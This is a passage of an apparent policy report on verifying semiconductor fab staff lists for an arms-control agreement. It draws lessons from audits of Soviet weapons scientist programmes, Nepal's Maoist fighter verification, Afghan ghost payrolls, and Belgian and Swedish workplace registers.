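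In the same records, 972 people, or 15%, were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff.

The Energy Department objected that GAO had chosen its 97 projects by judgement. That is a fair reason not to apply the 54% to all 929 projects, but it doesn't change what the records of the 97 contain. The department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations, including a stricter process for verifying backgrounds. It rejected the main one, to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying it had already done so.

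For a fab's staff list, inspectors would need to verify skills rather than a weapons background. If they run the subtraction separately for each scarce speciality, they have to know that a declared lithography engineer really is one, and a bank transfer doesn't show that. The incentive to misreport would probably also be reversed, since a Russian scientist might hide expertise, whereas a state padding its list would exaggerate it, perhaps by promoting technicians on paper.

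GAO also compared the people the Energy Department had reviewed with the people who were paid, which is close to a reconciliation. The proposal for a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine listed 18 people. The foundation paid 24, only 5 of whom were on that list. Another project, a search for useful biological compounds in Russia, grew from 27 proposed participants to 152 paid ones. GAO found no updated list in the department's files and no sign that anyone had reviewed the additional people.

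Staff turnover could explain this mismatch without fraud, since months or more could pass between a proposal and the start of work. The foundation said it left it to the national laboratories to tell the department about staff changes. Both lists existed, and comparing 18 names with 24 takes a few minutes, but apparently nobody was assigned to do it. An agreement on fabs would need to specify who compares the lists and how often, and require a date on each version. Otherwise, ordinary turnover would soon produce more mismatches than inspectors could explain.

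### The hours outside the project

In 1999, GAO reported that some people paid through the Energy Department's programme were still working on weapons. It had stronger evidence from a sister programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the department launched in 1998 to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia designed and built its nuclear weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported that the initiative employed about 370 people, including many weapons scientists who worked mainly part-time. Russian officials said that most of the scientists receiving the money continued to work on weapons of mass destruction and drew a state salary for it.

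About 40% of the programme's employment came from a computing centre in Sarov. Its director told GAO that the part-time staff also did weapons-related work at the city's design institute, which paid them as well. A visitor to the computing centre would have found programmers working on models for the oil and gas industry.

These second jobs were mostly within the rules. The science centres' project agreements let participants continue research for their institutes, which in Russia could include research on nuclear weapons. Congress barred the Energy Department's main programme from paying people who were currently working on chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, but the ban did not mention nuclear weapons design. The scientists and their directors therefore had little to hide, and GAO could learn about the second jobs by asking. Because of this openness, the case can't show how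 often such checks would catch a state that was concealing diversion. It does show that a person can pass an identity check, a payment check and a time-sheet audit while holding another job in the field that worries the inspectors.

Nobody monitored the unbilled time. The science centres and their auditors could see only the records of the projects they funded, so they could not even check whether a scientist was drawing pay from someone else for the same days. GAO obtained the centres' figures for 2000, which show how much time this left open:

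| Days worked on US-funded projects in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% |

The centres defined full-time work as 220 days a year. If everyone in the table worked the most days their row allows, the 6,544 scientists worked about 614,000 days in total, or 43% of full-time work. If everyone worked the fewest, the share was 21%. Their work was therefore equivalent to that of between 1,360 and 2,790 full-time scientists. Including projects funded only by other donors would raise these figures somewhat.

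The subtraction for a fab needs the same correction. If Q is still the number of qualified people and hᵢ is the share of person i's working time that inspectors have confirmed, then the labour left over is

Q − Σhᵢ

and each name counts as a full person only if h is 1. Counted by name, the 6,544 scientists would all drop out of the residual pool. Counted by time, they leave the equivalent of 3,750 to 5,180 full-time people in it. That is again only an upper limit.

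Reported employment figures can also be misleading. The Energy Department said its programme had created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but GAO found in 2007 that 898 were part-time, and some of those may have been held by people still employed at a weapons institute. The department based the total on what companies and institutes chose to report. One Russian institute had reported 350 jobs but could account for no more than 160 when auditors visited, most of them part-time. An official at a large American company had estimated its job count by dividing the company's spending at the institutes by the average salary of its engineers in Moscow.

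The State Department agreed with GAO's main findings in 2001. It defended the Russian and Ukrainian specialists who did most of the monitoring, saying that they met Western standards and that most were former weapons scientists now committed to the programme's aims. It thought tracking scientists when they were not working for the centres would be impractical, though it gave examples of how it stayed in touch with current and past participants.

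That answer is reasonable for a grant programme meant to give scientists enough income that they would not sell secrets abroad. A second salary from a Russian institute did not undermine that purpose. An agreement that uses a staff list to limit a secret fab has to account for the hours staff might work elsewhere, so it would have to require them to declare any other employer and give inspectors the right to see that employer's records.

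Comparing two accurate sets of records could reveal an overlap without surveillance of the scientist. Suppose a scientist billed 100 days to a science centre and drew pay for 220 days of attendance at a weapons institute. That makes 320 days in a year with only about 260 weekdays, so the scientist either worked most weekends or was paid twice for some days. But a secret fab would not hand over its payroll, so inspectors would have to look for the missing hours in the declared fab's records, as in the worked example later.

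## Padded rolls of fighters in Nepal and Afghanistan

The science centres knew that the people they paid existed, but in Nepal and Afghanistan outsiders had to work from lists with far more names than the forces had members. Nepal's Maoists appear to have padded their list with real people recruited for the count. Afghan commanders kept soldiers and police on the payroll who had died, left or never existed. An identity check can expose invented soldiers, but not real people who were recruited shortly before a count.

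### Registration and interviews in Nepal

Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels ended a ten-year civil war with a peace agreement in late 2006. The Maoist army moved into 28 camps, where the UN Mission in Nepal (UNMIN) registered people and weapons. The parties still had to negotiate the army's future, and critics accused the Maoists of inflating its size to gain influence, according to Dawn's *Nepal Maoist army checks*.

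UN News' *Nepal* (2007) reported that by February 2007 UNMIN, the UN mission in Nepal, had registered more than 30,850 people but only about 3,420 weapons, or one for every nine people. Ian Martin, who led the mission, was already voicing "grave concern" that some Maoists had left the camps.

A second phase, to establish who was eligible to stay, began on 19 June 2007. Martin, in *Nepal*, explained that UNMIN's arms monitors would lead the teams, with registration staff from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The news article *UN Nepal mission rejects criticism over Maoist verification* quotes a 2009 statement by the mission describing the procedure. The teams interviewed each person separately and in confidence, and referred doubtful cases to a higher level. A fighter had to have joined before 25 May 2006 and been born before 25 May 1988. The government and the Maoists had agreed that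 a fighter did not need a weapon to qualify. Each person showed a Maoist army identity card to prove service.

Anyone who did not come for an interview automatically lost their place. At a press conference transcribed by RAOnline, Martin confirmed that these people would no longer count as Maoist army personnel in talks about the fighters' future.

UNMIN (2007) published the results on 27 December. The rejections in the first two rows below follow by subtraction.

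| Group | People | Verified | Did not appear | Rejected after interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered in the first phase | 31,318 | 18,923 | 8,640 | 3,755 |
| Presented only in the second phase | 932 | 679 | 0 | 253 |
| Total | 32,250 | 19,602 | 8,640 | 4,008 |

The usual figures are therefore correct, but the total of 32,250 includes 932 latecomers, and the 4,008 "disqualified" are only the people the interviewers rejected. UNMIN also disqualified the 8,640 absentees. It verified 61% of all the names, or 83% of the people who turned up.

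The 4,008 included 2,973 who were under 18 on the cut-off date. The other 1,035 presumably joined too late, since the only other condition was the joining date.

### Prachanda's video

On 2 January 2008, a week after UNMIN published these results, the Maoist leader Pushpa Kamal Dahal, known as Prachanda, spoke to fighters at Shaktikhor, one of the camps the mission was monitoring. The date comes from *"The fierce one" speaks with forked tongue*, a news report reposted online. Prachanda said that the Maoist army's real strength was about 7,000 and that the Maoists had told UNMIN it was 35,000. Nepalese television broadcast a video of the speech in May 2009, just after he had resigned as prime minister in a dispute over the army chief. Maoist politicians confirmed that the video was authentic, according to *Nepal Maoists say they recruited 23,000 rebels after truce*.

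Prachanda told a press conference on 6 May that the tape was 18 months old and no longer relevant. He had been addressing his cadres at a time when nobody knew whether elections would go ahead, as The Himalayan Times' *THT 10 YEARS AGO* (2009) recounts. He also said the army really had more than 100,000 fighters, according to Sarkar's *Nepal PM defends leaked tape, says he has over 100,000 fighters*.

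Each number suited its audience, because fighters would have enjoyed hearing that their leader had outwitted the UN, while he needed to deny it to the press. The lower number has some independent support. Analysts cited by Dawn in 2007 put the wartime army at about 10,000 and said the Maoists had packed it with new recruits as the peace deal took shape. Part of the gap might also come from different definitions of a fighter.

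Nepal's major parties accused UNMIN of verifying the fighters irresponsibly, according to myRepublica's *'It's not a moment for business as usual'*. The mission replied that it had applied the conditions the parties gave it. An association of victims of Maoist violence demanded a recount and reported that a UNMIN official had responded that the mission was ready to verify again if the parties agreed, according to The Himalayan Times' *Maoist victims cry for fresh PLA count* (2009). The parties agreed to a new verification only in late 2011, and 17,074 of the 19,602 fighters took part, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*. The other 2,528 could have left during the four years between the counts, so the recount does not show how many had been genuine.

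### Why a recruit passes the count

If the army really had 7,000 members and UNMIN verified all of them, at least 12,600 of the 19,602 people it verified had joined too late. Interviewers rejected 1,035 people for joining too late, so they would have caught at most 8% of the adult latecomers they interviewed. If the army had 10,000 members, as the analysts estimated, that share would rise only to about 10%.

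A headcount would have done no better, because a late recruit was alive, slept in the camp and answered to the name on the card. Interviewers had to establish whether the person had belonged to the army on a day more than a year earlier, and someone who joined later looked no different. Their evidence was the card, issued by the Maoist army, which wanted a high number, and the recruit's own story, which others could help rehearse. Interviewers rejected nearly three times as many people for their age as for joining late, presumably because they could judge a teenager's age partly by looking.

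The rejection rates are weak evidence of such rehearsal. By the end of June, UNMIN had disqualified about 900 of 3,000 people at one camp, or 30%, compared with 17% of everyone it interviewed that year. The overall rate may be lower because people in later camps had time to find out what the interviewers asked, although the camps may simply have differed.

More recruits may have stayed away to avoid an interview than were rejected at one. If all 8,640 absentees were latecomers who expected to fail, the process excluded about 43% of the late recruits, based on Prachanda's figure of 7,000 genuine fighters. But people had been leaving the camps since at least February, so some of the absentees were probably genuine fighters who had gone elsewhere.

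A state could pad a fab's staff list in the same way. It could hire 500 chemistry graduates, give them badges and lockers, and list them as process engineers in place of 500 experienced people it had moved to a secret site. The graduates would be present at every headcount. Inspectors would have one advantage over UNMIN, because they could ask an engineer to diagnose a fault on the machine he or she supposedly runs. They could also set a cut-off date, as Nepal's parties did, but they would need proof of employment that the state could not backdate, such as a payroll file whose digital fingerprint they had recorded earlier.

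### Ghost soldiers and police in Afghanistan

The United States spent more than $2.3 billion on Afghan army salaries between 2009 and 2014, and over $300 million a year on the police. After 13 years of aid, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress had created to oversee such spending, found no assurance that the personnel and payroll data were accurate.

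SIGAR's *Afghan National Police* (2015) defines a ghost employee as a fictional person whose salary somebody else collects. The meaning used here for a fab also includes a real person who never comes to work. Both kinds were on payrolls in Afghanistan. The US embassy in Kabul reported that police chiefs were "creating 'ghost policemen'" to collect illegal payments. American defence officials said that some dead soldiers stayed on the payroll to give their families an income, because there was no official death benefit. Stars and Stripes' *Afghanistan security forces strength at lowest level since 2015* described a SIGAR investigation that found former police still receiving pay after they had resigned or lost their jobs. Other soldiers were still in the army but away from their posts, including about 20% of combat troops in February 2008.

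All of them could draw pay because the payroll began with a unit commander's report of who had been present. Clerks at a higher headquarters calculated salaries from that report, the finance ministry released the money and banks paid it into individual accounts. Nobody from outside watched attendance being taken. Police officials in Balkh province told SIGAR that ordinary patrolmen, who made up about half the police, did not sign in, so their commander recorded their attendance for them. SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015) describes how auditors at an army unit in Herat found a roster of tick marks that one person seemed to have made. The American command that funded the salaries pointed out that soldiers who could not write might need to use ticks.

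Where there were no banks, a "trusted agent" chosen by the interior ministry collected the wages and handed them out in cash. In January 2014, 26,669 police, nearly one in five, got their pay this way. Neither the agent nor the recipient had to sign for it, and the American command thought corruption could take as much as half of a policeman's salary. Identity cards were little help in finding ghost police, because the ministry had issued about 300,000 cards to a force of fewer than 157,000 and did not take them back from people who left.

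In 2016, SIGAR quoted a description of ghost soldiers' salaries going to personal accounts for eight months. A state padding a fab's staff list could avoid leaving such a payment trail. Chinese public payrolls have also included phantom staff, which is one reason to consider China's social-insurance registry as a check later in this report.

### The units auditors could not reach

For the army audit, SIGAR's staff visited three units without saying beforehand that they would check who was there. They recorded the details of 134 people present, but the American command could match only 103 of them to the army's personnel database. The other 31 had no matching record. At the Herat unit, 17 people were absent. Officers said that five were on temporary duty elsewhere, four were on leave, three were in training and five had gone to the bank to collect their pay.

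A police logistics unit in Herat knew the auditors were coming, but its officials presented only 35 people as the entire unit, while the provincial records listed 73. The officials had not borrowed men from another unit to make up the difference, which a state defending a false staff list surely would do.

The UNDP administered the fund that paid the police and had hired a firm to check regularly that they were serving. In 2013 the firm verified 8,012 people across 33 provinces. But in at least three cases it chose its sample only from people present when it arrived. SIGAR calculated that doing this everywhere could have raised the share of successfully verified police from 59% to as much as 84%. Nepal had almost the same gap, with 61% of all names verified against 83% of those who appeared, but UNMIN counted every absentee as a failure. Inspectors at a fab should therefore draw their sample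 from the staff list before they enter the building.

The firm also struggled to reach insecure and remote places, and its plan did not explain how to replace them in the sample. American officers were not present when units took attendance, and as troops withdrew, fewer advisers remained who knew a unit well enough to notice that half of it was missing. The auditors could not confirm attendance at remote or insecure posts. Nor could they assume that the missing results would resemble the ones they had, because a commander whom nobody visits has more opportunity to list policemen who do not exist, and a soldier at a dangerous post has more reason to leave.

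The resulting uncertainty is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of listed people at sites that inspectors can visit, and p the share of those whom they find present. The share present across the whole list must then lie between

rp and rp + (1 − r)

If inspectors can visit sites with 70% of the names on a roll and find 90% of those people, the share of the whole roll that is actually present could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. A bigger sample at the accessible sites would not narrow this range. The same uncertainty would arise at a fab, even though it is a single accessible site, if its owner closed some buildings to inspectors for security reasons.

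Afghan officials could have counted troops in places where foreigners could not go. When SIGAR asked for every physical count of army personnel from 2013 and 2014, it received only one, covering 268 air force members in one province. The counting team could not verify 43 of them because they were absent.

### A salary tied to a body and a post

In 2016 the American command ordered a new computer system, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS), to close these gaps. To be enrolled, a soldier had to pass background and medical checks, provide biometric data such as fingerprints, and register a bank account. The system would then assign the soldier to one post on the list of authorised positions. Each month it would calculate pay from attendance and send the bank the amount to transfer.

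Two of these controls were supposed to stop invented soldiers. A link to the national biometric database would confirm that each record belonged to a real person and reveal anyone enrolled under two names. The list of authorised positions would limit the loss even if a false record got through, because a unit with 100 posts could not draw 130 salaries.

In practice, teams travelled to the units, stored the biometric data on an isolated system and wrote the personal details on paper. Clerks in Kabul typed up the forms four to six weeks later, using the old personnel system, and then transferred the records. They typed in the biometric number by hand. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) reports that auditors found a record with a fake number in the new system, APPS. Because nobody had built the link to the biometric database,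 APPS could not check whether a number was real.

### What happened to the reported strength

In mid-2019 the American command stopped reporting the numbers that Afghan units supplied and began counting only people enrolled in the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS). The total on 25 May was 272,465, with 180,869 in the army and 91,596 in the police, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal's *ANDSF is at the lowest level it has been*. This was 41,777 fewer than a year earlier. About 34,500 of that fall came in a single quarter, including nearly 25,000 from the police. By July the total was down to 253,850 (USAID OIG, 2019).

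The evidence does not fully support Task & Purpose's later claim that the new system had purged 42,000 non-existent soldiers. The command attributed the decline to the new way of counting, according to Small Wars Journal's *SIGAR's 44th Quarterly Report to Congress* (2019), and real soldiers whose forms had not yet been typed in would also have been left out of the total. The reported strength then rose by 7% in one quarter, according to SOF News' *SIGAR Quarterly Report on Afghanistan* (2020). If the rise started from the July figure, it reversed nearly all of the decline since May. Such a quick recovery could be due to late enrolment, or to commanders having learned how to enrol non-existent soldiers in the new system.

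TOLOnews reported that Afghanistan's defence ministry claimed the army had no ghost soldiers. By mid-2020 the Afghans' own count and the APPS total differed by 58,478 people, and the American command told SIGAR that it did not expect the two to ever match. It is still unknown how many of those 58,478 never existed.

The payroll figures also conflicted. SIGAR's *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) shows that the system's monthly report for April 2019 counted 74,560 defence ministry personnel who met the minimum requirements for pay, while the lists for the banks, drawn from the same attendance data, had 181,384 records. It also gives the Pentagon's explanation that the monthly report left out people whose posts had changed in a reorganisation. If that is right, a strict rule about authorised posts can exclude tens of thousands of real people because of an administrative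 change.

SIGAR questioned $232 million in salary payments made over about two years. The command had calculated $191.9 million of this outside APPS, including $32.4 million in back pay for people who were not registered in it. In a set of 175,195 records from early 2021, auditors found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and another 1,009 that were invalid, some of them a row of zeros. One record listed a soldier as having joined in 2050. At least $11.3 million had gone to 7,714 personnel whose biometric reference numbers did not appear in the biometric database, though some may have been real soldiers whose numbers had a mistyped digit.

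Pentagon officials said a monthly comparison with the biometric database, done by hand from August 2020, had removed more than 20,000 people from the system. They gave SIGAR no documents to support this and said the data in both systems had been destroyed during the 2021 withdrawal. They also said that the pandemic had halted physical counts and that the command's move to Qatar had left it unable to verify attendance.

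According to the audit, Pentagon officials said that the Afghan finance ministry could alter the payment lists undetected as long as the total stayed the same. Inspectors who compare only a fab's payroll totals will likewise miss a swapped name. The audit also found that people registered in APPS never received almost $55 million of the $354 million they earned between January and September 2020. Where a payroll works badly, a missing payment is therefore weak evidence that an employee doesn't exist.

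### What a fingerprint can prove

A fingerprint taken at enrolment proves that a living person was there that day, and comparing all the prints shows whether anyone has enrolled twice. Fingerprints would have exposed invented policemen if the number in each pay record had to lead to a real print. But a policeman who enrolled and left for good the next day would still have had a valid fingerprint record, as would a Maoist recruit who joined the week before registration.

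Enrolment would make inventing engineers at a fab harder, because the state would need a different living person for each name. A fab's false records would also be tidier than the Afghan ones, because a government could give each false engineer a valid, unique number in every database it controls. Afghan commanders padded their rolls separately and for their own profit, and clerks let the zeros and duplicates through.

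Enrolling fingerprints would not expose a diverted worker, who can give a genuine print. To do that, inspectors would have to take the print again at the cleanroom door, on a reader they control, or carry out repeated unannounced headcounts. The worked example later estimates how many headcounts a fab would need.

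## Belgium and Sweden: checking who is on site against a register

Labour inspectors in Belgium and Sweden have an easier task than the auditors in Afghanistan, who could trust neither the commanders' attendance reports nor the pay system that replaced them. The inspectors trust the government's records and suspect only the employer. They can arrive unannounced, ask the people at work who they are, and look up each name in a record that should already exist. Both countries designed this check to find unlisted workers, on whom employers pay no tax or social contributions. It is much weaker against ghost employees, because they are not there to be questioned.

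### Belgium's two registers

A Belgian employer must send the National Social Security Office an electronic message, known as Dimona (short for "immediate declaration" in French and Dutch), whenever a worker joins or leaves. The employer must declare a new worker by the moment work begins, according to the Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 61/2026* (2026), a ruling by Belgium's constitutional court. An inspector who finds someone at work can therefore tell at once whether the employer has declared that person. The European Labour Authority's *DIMONA (Déclaration IMmédiate/ONmiddellijke Aangifte)* (2025) says the system's design allows undeclared employees to be identified immediately.

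Employers also have a deadline for cancelling a declaration, normally the end of the day it covers. Without one, an employer could declare everybody in the morning and in the evening cancel the workers no inspector had seen. Prosecutors in Limburg charged three people and four companies in fruit growing, mainly over late cancellations involving 188 workers. The growers replied that they had been negligent but acted in good faith. A fab's staff list would need a similar deadline, because a state that could amend yesterday's list could make it match whatever inspectors had found.

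Dimona ties a worker to an employer but does not show where the person is working today. In some sectors, a second system called Checkin@Work records each person, their company and the site every day. The site's number comes from a declaration that the main contractor files before work starts. The law firm ALTIUS's *Posting workers to Belgium* explains that this declaration is compulsory for works worth €30,000 or more, and for smaller ones that involve subcontractors. The attendance record therefore covers people from many firms on one site, including the self-employed. A fab's own payroll would miss these people, who might include a supplier's engineers or workers on labour dispatch.

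The rules differ by sector, and those for construction are about to change:

| Sector | Threshold | Who registers | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and other work on property, until the end of 2026 | Works of €500,000 or more | Employer or worker, on site or remotely, also in advance | The day |
| Slaughter and meat processing | None, for plants under the food safety agency | Employer or worker, on site or remotely, also in advance | The day |
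| Cleaning buildings for clients, since September 2024 | Same as for other work on property | The worker, in real time | Arrival, departure and breaks |
| Construction, from 1 January 2027 | Works of €500,000 or more | The worker, on site and in real time | Arrival and departure |

In the older version, an employer can use an online form that takes names from Dimona and registers many workers for several days at once, according to Working in Belgium's *Checkinatwork*, the government's guide for foreign firms. The attendance record is then partly a copy of the register, so the two would match perfectly even if half the workers had stayed at home.

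Cleaning firms have no such option. The employer supplies the device and workers must register themselves, according to Working in Belgium's *Check In and Out at Work*. Rob Beenders, the minister responsible for fighting social fraud, told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the construction system could not show precisely when a worker left, according to the committee's report (Samyn, 2026). In May, parliament passed the requirement to register electronically when leaving a construction site. The government approved the implementing decree in July and sent it to the king for signature (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre, *Obligation d'enregistrement électronique à la sortie d'un chantier*, 2026).

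Recording departure times makes a missing worker harder to explain. Today, if a registered worker is not on the site, the foreman can say that the worker went home at noon. From January, the record should show that departure, and if it does not, either the worker forgot to register it or somebody made a false entry. The reform will also produce some mismatches that involve no deception. The Hoge Raad voor Preventie en Bescherming op het werk's *Advies nr. 281* (2026), an opinion from Belgium's advisory council on workplace safety, supported the change but warned that foreign workers would struggle to register at sites without a device, because they apparently could not use the mobile app.

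Belgian inspectors may pass the construction database's contents to foreign inspection services, on request or on their own initiative. In its opinion *Advies nr. 24/2026* (2026), the Belgian data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit) did not object to this in principle, but insisted on legal safeguards for any transfer outside the European Economic Area. It also found the seven-year retention period proportionate. This is relevant to a treaty because at least one state has accepted that foreign officials may see who was on a given building site on a given day, although few building sites are as sensitive as a fab.

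### What an employer risks

Belgium raised its fines by a quarter for offences committed from 1 February 2026, by increasing the multiplier applied to the amounts in the code from 8 to 10, according to *Belgium* (2026) by the tax advisers Vialto Partners. Failure to declare a worker is an offence at the most serious of four levels. At that level, an individual now faces a criminal fine of €6,000 to €70,000 and a company one of €30,000 to €720,000, according to the safety organisation Prevent. A company that broke the law deliberately pays at least €360,000.

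For Dimona offences, the court multiplies the fine by the number of workers concerned, up to 100 times the maximum fine for one worker. A company with ten undeclared workers would be fined at least €300,000, unless the court found mitigating circumstances. In the fruit growers' case, under the older, lower amounts, the minimum fine was €902,400 for each individual and about €4.5 million for each company. The prosecutors were willing to have 90% of the amount suspended.

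Attendance offences carry lower fines. Neglecting registration on a building site is a level 3 offence for an employer and a level 1 offence for a worker, according to *Flash inspections in the construction area in March 2026* by the personnel services company Securex. With the new multiplier, the employer faces a criminal fine of €2,000 to €20,000 and the worker an administrative fine of €100 to €1,000.

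### An inspection in Antwerp

Belgian inspectors announce some campaigns in advance, but they give only the sector and month. They can enter any workplace without the employer's consent. Inspectors identify the people at work, look them up in Dimona and, where it applies, the attendance record, and then try to explain any mismatches. The Antwerp labour court describes an inspection in which almost everything matched (Arbeidsrechtbank Antwerpen, 2025).

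On Sunday 22 October 2023, inspectors found a man and a woman cleaning a building in Antwerp. Only the woman had identity papers. The man gave a name, and the woman produced a bank card with that name on it. He said that he was only helping her and that he had a full-time job collecting orders in a warehouse, and he showed his time card as proof. An inspector photographed him.

Dimona records confirmed that a person of that name had worked at the warehouse since September 2020, first through a staffing agency and, from June 2023, directly for the company. But the photograph in the national population register showed someone else. On 14 November the inspectors went to the warehouse with local police and asked for the employee by name. A personnel adviser said he was at work, and the inspectors recognised him as the man from the building in Antwerp. He admitted that he was a Nigerian without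 a residence permit and had been using a friend's identity for three years.

The friend had never worked there. His name was on the contract and the wages went into his bank account, but the worker held the bank card. According to the worker, nobody had asked to see an identity card when he started, and the warehouse later accepted a copy. The worker said he had paid nothing for the favour. The friend agreed, except for some tax refunds that the worker had passed on. The Flemish authorities fined the friend €2,400, which he contested in court.

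The Dimona entry, the pay and the time card agreed because all three relied on the same false identification. A headcount at the warehouse would have agreed too, because a man who answered to the right name was there doing the job. Inspectors discovered the fraud only because they happened to meet him elsewhere and compared his face with a photograph that his employer did not control.

A state could hide a diverted worker by sending an experienced lithography engineer to a secret site and having a recent graduate take over the engineer's name, badge and salary at the declared fab. The graduate would pass every unannounced visit, and neither the payroll nor the badge log would show a gap. Inspectors would have to compare faces with photos taken before the agreement, preferably ones the state doesn't control, such as those in old visa applications to other countries. The technical questions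 suggested earlier for newly hired graduates might also expose the substitute.

The friend agreed to have the false employment declarations deleted, and when officials checked in October 2024, the wage records no longer linked him to either employer. The correction was right, but anyone consulting the register today would see no sign that it had been wrong for three years. Inspectors at a fab should therefore keep dated copies of the registry records they consult, or at least digital fingerprints of them.

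### The Swedish staff ledger

Since 1 January 2007, Sweden has required restaurants and hairdressers to keep a staff ledger (*personalliggare*) on their premises, with a running list of the people at work. The tax agency, Skatteverket, can visit unannounced to compare the ledger with the people present, and it charges a fee if the ledger is missing or deficient. The government (Regeringen) later added laundries and construction. Its *Personalliggare i fler verksamheter* (2017) proposed extending the requirement to vehicle servicing, food and tobacco wholesalers, and body and beauty care, and new sectors were added in July 2018.

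Because the ledger is written on the spot, an employer can in principle add a name when the inspector arrives. The tax agency can also check the name against the wages the employer later reports, where an unlisted worker should leave a lasting trace.

In the first evaluation, in 2009, the tax agency estimated that the ledger had raised declared wages in 2007 by 5 to 8% in restaurants and by 2 to 7% at hairdressers, according to *Personalliggares effekter*, a study from the retail research institute Handelns forskningsinstitut. But a later evaluation by the agency, Skatteverket's *Hur påverkas restaurang- och byggbranschen av personalliggare*, found that the ledger had increased the number of employees in restaurants but had no effect, or possibly a weak positive one, on the total wage bill.

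Employers declared more workers but the same total pay, so the average declared pay per worker fell. According to the agency, this is because the people who moved into declared work were more often poorly educated or born outside Europe, and earned less than others. Some employers may instead have declared a worker for a few hours a week, enough to put the name in the books, and kept paying for the rest in cash. An inspector can use a ledger to confirm that a waiter is listed, but not that the employer declares all the waiter's hours. The same problem arose with the former Soviet weapons scientists.

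The later evaluation also found that visits interrupted a downward trend in reported wages among firms whose wage bill was below the median in the month before. This happened in both restaurants and construction, and the effect lasted. It is some evidence that visits affect what firms report, but firms often recover after a low month anyway, so part of the improvement may have happened without an inspection.

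Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, was harsher, concluding that ledger checks have a limited ability to find undeclared work and that reforms against such work had not yet had the intended effect. Much of what the tax agency corrected after its checks seems to have been errors other than undeclared work. The auditors considered the agency's tools and powers insufficient against complicated, systematic schemes. A state hiding engineers would be running such a scheme, with far more resources than a restaurant owner has.

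The agency still makes many visits, with 8,188 checks of cash registers and staff ledgers combined in 2025. In a campaign on Stockholm building sites that year, it worked with the police and the work environment authority and found shortcomings at just under 20% of firms, a smaller share than in 2023. Skatteverket pointed out that the 2025 campaign had concentrated on larger sites, which more often have a ledger, so firms may not have improved much. A shortcoming can also be a missing ledger and need not involve an unlisted worker.

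Still, almost a fifth of firms fell short despite facing a fee, so inspectors should expect careless errors in a fab's first staff list too.

Sweden is also changing its rules. The government bill *Effektivare kontrollmöjligheter i systemen för rot, rut, grön teknik och personalliggare* (Regeringen) would allow inspection visits for an additional purpose. In July 2026 the Swedish Tax Agency (2026) assessed draft regulations that would replace those it adopted in 2015.

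### From person to list, and from list to person

Accountants check warehouse stock in two directions, because each check misses errors that the other finds. They pick items off the shelf and look for them in the books, which reveals unrecorded goods. They also pick entries in the books and look for the items, which reveals recorded goods that do not exist.

A Belgian or Swedish inspector mostly checks whether the people on site are in the register. Suppose a fab lists 3,000 shift workers, of whom 60 are ghost employees, and a quarter of the real workforce is on duty at any time. Inspectors who arrive at night and identify all 735 people in the building will find every one of them on the list. They could repeat this every night for a year without detecting any of the ghost employees.

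To find the ghosts, inspectors have to draw names from the list and ask to see the people. This takes more work than checking the people on site against the list, because most absences are innocent. If inspectors draw 100 of the 3,000 names at random, about 75 of those people will not be on duty. Only about two of the 75 will be ghosts, and the rest will be off shift, on holiday or ill. When someone is on site but not on the list, inspectors can ask them on the spot who they are and who pays them.

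The crew roster would help here, because inspectors could collect that night's roster at the gate and draw their 100 names from it. They might then find ten people missing, say eight on leave or off sick and the same two ghosts, which is few enough to follow up one by one. The state could try to leave its ghosts off the roster on the night of a visit, so it should have to file rosters before it knows when inspectors are coming. A name never listed as on duty when inspectors come would then stand out after several visits. The worked example later covers how many names to draw.

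The Belgian reform would make this second test easier, although its purpose is to give inspectors a more accurate picture of the work done and to improve safety. If arrivals and departures are recorded in real time, an inspector can check who should be in the building at that moment and ask to see any of them. At a fab, the readers on the cleanroom doors could provide the same kind of list, if inspectors had reason to trust the equipment.

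### Jobs that exist only on paper

Ordinary employers sometimes have a reason to invent workers. Swedish employers report each person's pay to the tax agency, Skatteverket, every month, and other authorities increasingly rely on the figures. The social insurance agency has used them since 2020 to decide claims for sickness and parental benefits. The pensions agency, the employment service, the migration agency and the unemployment funds use them too, according to *Falska inkomstuppgifter i arbetsgivardeklarationer*, Skatteverket's report on the scale of false income data in the monthly returns. An employer can report a salary for an accomplice who does no work, and the accomplice can then claim benefits based on it.

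A ledger visit would not expose this, because the ledger lists only the people at work that day. The accomplice is missing from both the ledger and the premises, so the two match.

The tax agency does look for listed people when it checks the population register. In 2025 it made 3,083 visits where it had failed to reach a registered person and suspected a false entry. It started with a name and an address and checked whether anybody was there, as inspectors would have to do with a fab's staff list.

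In both countries, an honestly run registry also makes it expensive to declare staff who don't exist, because the employer owes tax and social contributions on every declared salary. A restaurant that invented ten cooks would have to pay these every month or explain to the tax agency why it hadn't. The deterrent is weaker for a state that invents engineers at a fab it owns, because the state would be paying the contributions to itself and also controls the registry.

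## Factory labour audits in China and falsified payrolls

Auditors working for foreign brands at supplier factories in China usually have only the factory's own payroll and time records and what its workers are willing to tell them. Many factories have learned to make the records and the workers' accounts agree. A labour inspector in Belgium or Sweden, by contrast, can check a worker's name against a government register that the employer cannot secretly alter.

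Brands adopted factory labour audits in the 1990s, after consumers and activists criticised clothing and shoe companies for relying on child labour and sweatshops. Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020) recounts that the industry modelled the "social audit" on financial audits but made it voluntary. According to Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson, in a 2021 volume from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, a brand was supposed to write a code of conduct, send auditors to check whether suppliers followed it, and give more orders to those that did. A factory that failed could lose its customer, so even one with poor conditions had a strong reason to pass.

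### An audit day

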